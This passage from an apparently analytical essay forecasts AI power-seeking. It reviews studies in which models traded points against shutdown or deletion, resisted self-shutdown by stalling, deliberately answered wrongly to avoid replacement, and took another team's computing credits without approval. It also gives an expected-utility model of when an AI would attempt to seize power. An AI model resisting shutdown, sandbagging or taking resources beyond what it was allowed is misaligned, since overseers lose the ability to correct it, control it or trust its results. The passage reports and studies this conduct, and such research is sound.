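A forecast also has to allow for falling costs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year after two years.

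*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead used posted prices, adjusted for quality, and found that they fell by only about half in a year. The table applies each rate to the search rule, starting from a cost of 0.02 per look.

| Fall in cost over a year | New cost of a look | Best threshold | Average looks | Total cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2.1-fold | 0.0096 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.07 |
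| 4.7-fold | 0.0043 | 0.91 | 11 | 0.05 |
| 13-fold | 0.0015 | 0.94 | 18 | 0.03 |
| 75-fold | 0.00027 | 0.98 | 43 | 0.01 |

At Roodman and Bye's rate, an agent that settled for 0.8 only because looking was costly would hold out for 0.94 a year later. It would look more than three times as often, but its total search cost would still be lower. However, Zhu found that the market cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. If each look is a whole task like these, the first row of the table may apply.

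The calculation is only an illustration. It uses the prices customers pay, which the AI itself may not have to pay. Much of what it takes to gain power, such as building factories or winning people's trust, isn't computation and won't get cheaper or easier at the same rate. Cheaper computation would also help the people and rival AI systems that guard whatever the AI is trying to get.

How much an AI achieves may also depend little on its own effort. A lazy AI could hand work to a helper, as in the delegation argument, or run many copies of itself. Stewart's upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Each agent could be lazy by human standards and do only one hour of unassigned work towards a shared goal, and the total would still equal a year's full-time work by about a million people.

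The agents would have to share a goal and coordinate, which isn't guaranteed. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip-making AI might not try to seize everything, because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs it might not be able to control. An AI that takes this risk seriously has a reason to limit itself, whether or not it is lazy.

### What models give up to stay on

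Researchers can estimate how much an AI values its own survival by seeing what it gives up to avoid shutdown or deletion. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told them to maximise their points but attached a drawback to picking 3, such as a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion. The drawback's severity ranged from 0 to 10, and each model made 50 choices at each level. A model that picked 2 to avoid the drawback gave up one point.

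The switching point is the severity at which the fitted curve gives the model an even chance of picking 3.

| Model | Switching point for deletion | Switching point for shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.5 | None, because its choices did not vary |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | Below the scale |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | Above the scale |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

A severity of 4 meant a 40% chance of deletion, and 5 meant 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40% risk to gain a point but refused a 50% risk. If it was weighing the risk against the points, it treated deletion as being as bad as losing between 2 and 2.5 points. Claude Opus 4.1 refused even a 10% risk, so by the same reasoning it treated deletion as worse than losing 10 points. But the points couldn't be exchanged for anything, so we can't tell from these figures what either model would give up outside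 the game.

Most of the results were less orderly. The researchers tested 48 combinations of model and drawback or reward, and found no trade-off in 26 and only a weak one in 17. They judged the other five to be coherent, and three of those concerned deletion. GPT-4o seems to have reacted to the word "shutdown" alone. Its fitted curve implies that it picked 3 only about 10% of the time even at severity 0, when the shutdown lasted no time. When the game offered free time for picking 2, the amount made almost no difference to GPT-5 or to either Claude model in the table.

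A model might avoid shutdown only to keep earning points. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost as before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the extra point more often. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers took as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect shrank only from 0.20 to 0.16, and this version had a fifth as many choices, which could account for the loss of significance.

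In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models simulated tools and decisions about their own future, such as whether to shut themselves down, report their own faults or hand their work to a replacement. The agents resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when asked to give up access or computing power. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) warn that existing behavioural tests of this general kind often lack matched controls or a penalty for acting.

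The agents' behavior depended on what they stood to lose. They resisted and the required step didn't happen in 24% of runs when they faced deletion, compared with 12% when they faced restrictions instead. In a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it wouldn't.

Some of the resistance protected things other than the agent itself. A coding agent asked to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Limited ability explains some of the other cases, such as those in which agents ended the conversation too early.

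Laziness would not prevent all of this resistance, because staying on is sometimes easier. When the agents had to carry out the step themselves, most of those that resisted agreed to do it and then put it off or did nothing. This prevented the step in 82% of the cases of resistance. When the step would happen automatically unless they intervened, they resisted slightly more often but stopped it in fewer than half of those cases. Either an aversion to effort or a reluctance to interfere could explain the difference.

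*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested less dramatic forms of power-seeking and some related shortcuts. For example, an agent short of computing credits could take them from another team without approval. Ten models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference.

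These agents' use of the shortcut depended on how useful it was and whether they had another way to succeed. In most of the cases the researchers confirmed by reading the records, the agent had tried the official route first. This is weak evidence of a standing desire for power, but it suggests that an agent may take resources it shouldn't when the official route fails.

### What a forecast would need

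To predict whether a particular AI would try to gain power, a forecaster would need to estimate five quantities, all as the AI itself weighs them:

- V, the value to the AI of the power it would gain
- k, the cost of the attempt, counting only costs that affect the AI's choices
- A, the value of the best thing it could do instead
- p, the chance of success
- F, the penalty for failure

If the AI weighs all of them and maximises expected utility, it makes the attempt when

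pV − (1 − p)F − k > A

which means that p must be greater than (A + k + F)/(V + F). The first row below uses invented values of V = 100, k = 5, A = 20 and F = 50. Each later row changes one of them.

| What changes | Chance of success the AI needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The attempt has no cost | 47% |
| The cost is four times as high | 60% |
| The alternative is three times as good | 77% |
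| Failure has no penalty | 25% |
| Failure is ten times as bad | 88% |
| Power is worth ten times as much | 7% |

With these numbers, the cost of effort matters less than the other quantities. It would matter more for a small prize, such as the sunlight that reaches Earth. V is the hardest to estimate because an AI may never have had a chance at great power, so nobody has seen what it would give up to get it. The penalty F depends on what the AI cares about, so shutdown isn't a penalty for an AI that doesn't mind it.

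The AI's estimate of p may also be wrong. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested often called tasks feasible and then failed at them. An AI that was equally overconfident about gaining power might attempt it when a better-informed one with the same goals would not. It would probably fail, but it could do a lot of damage first.
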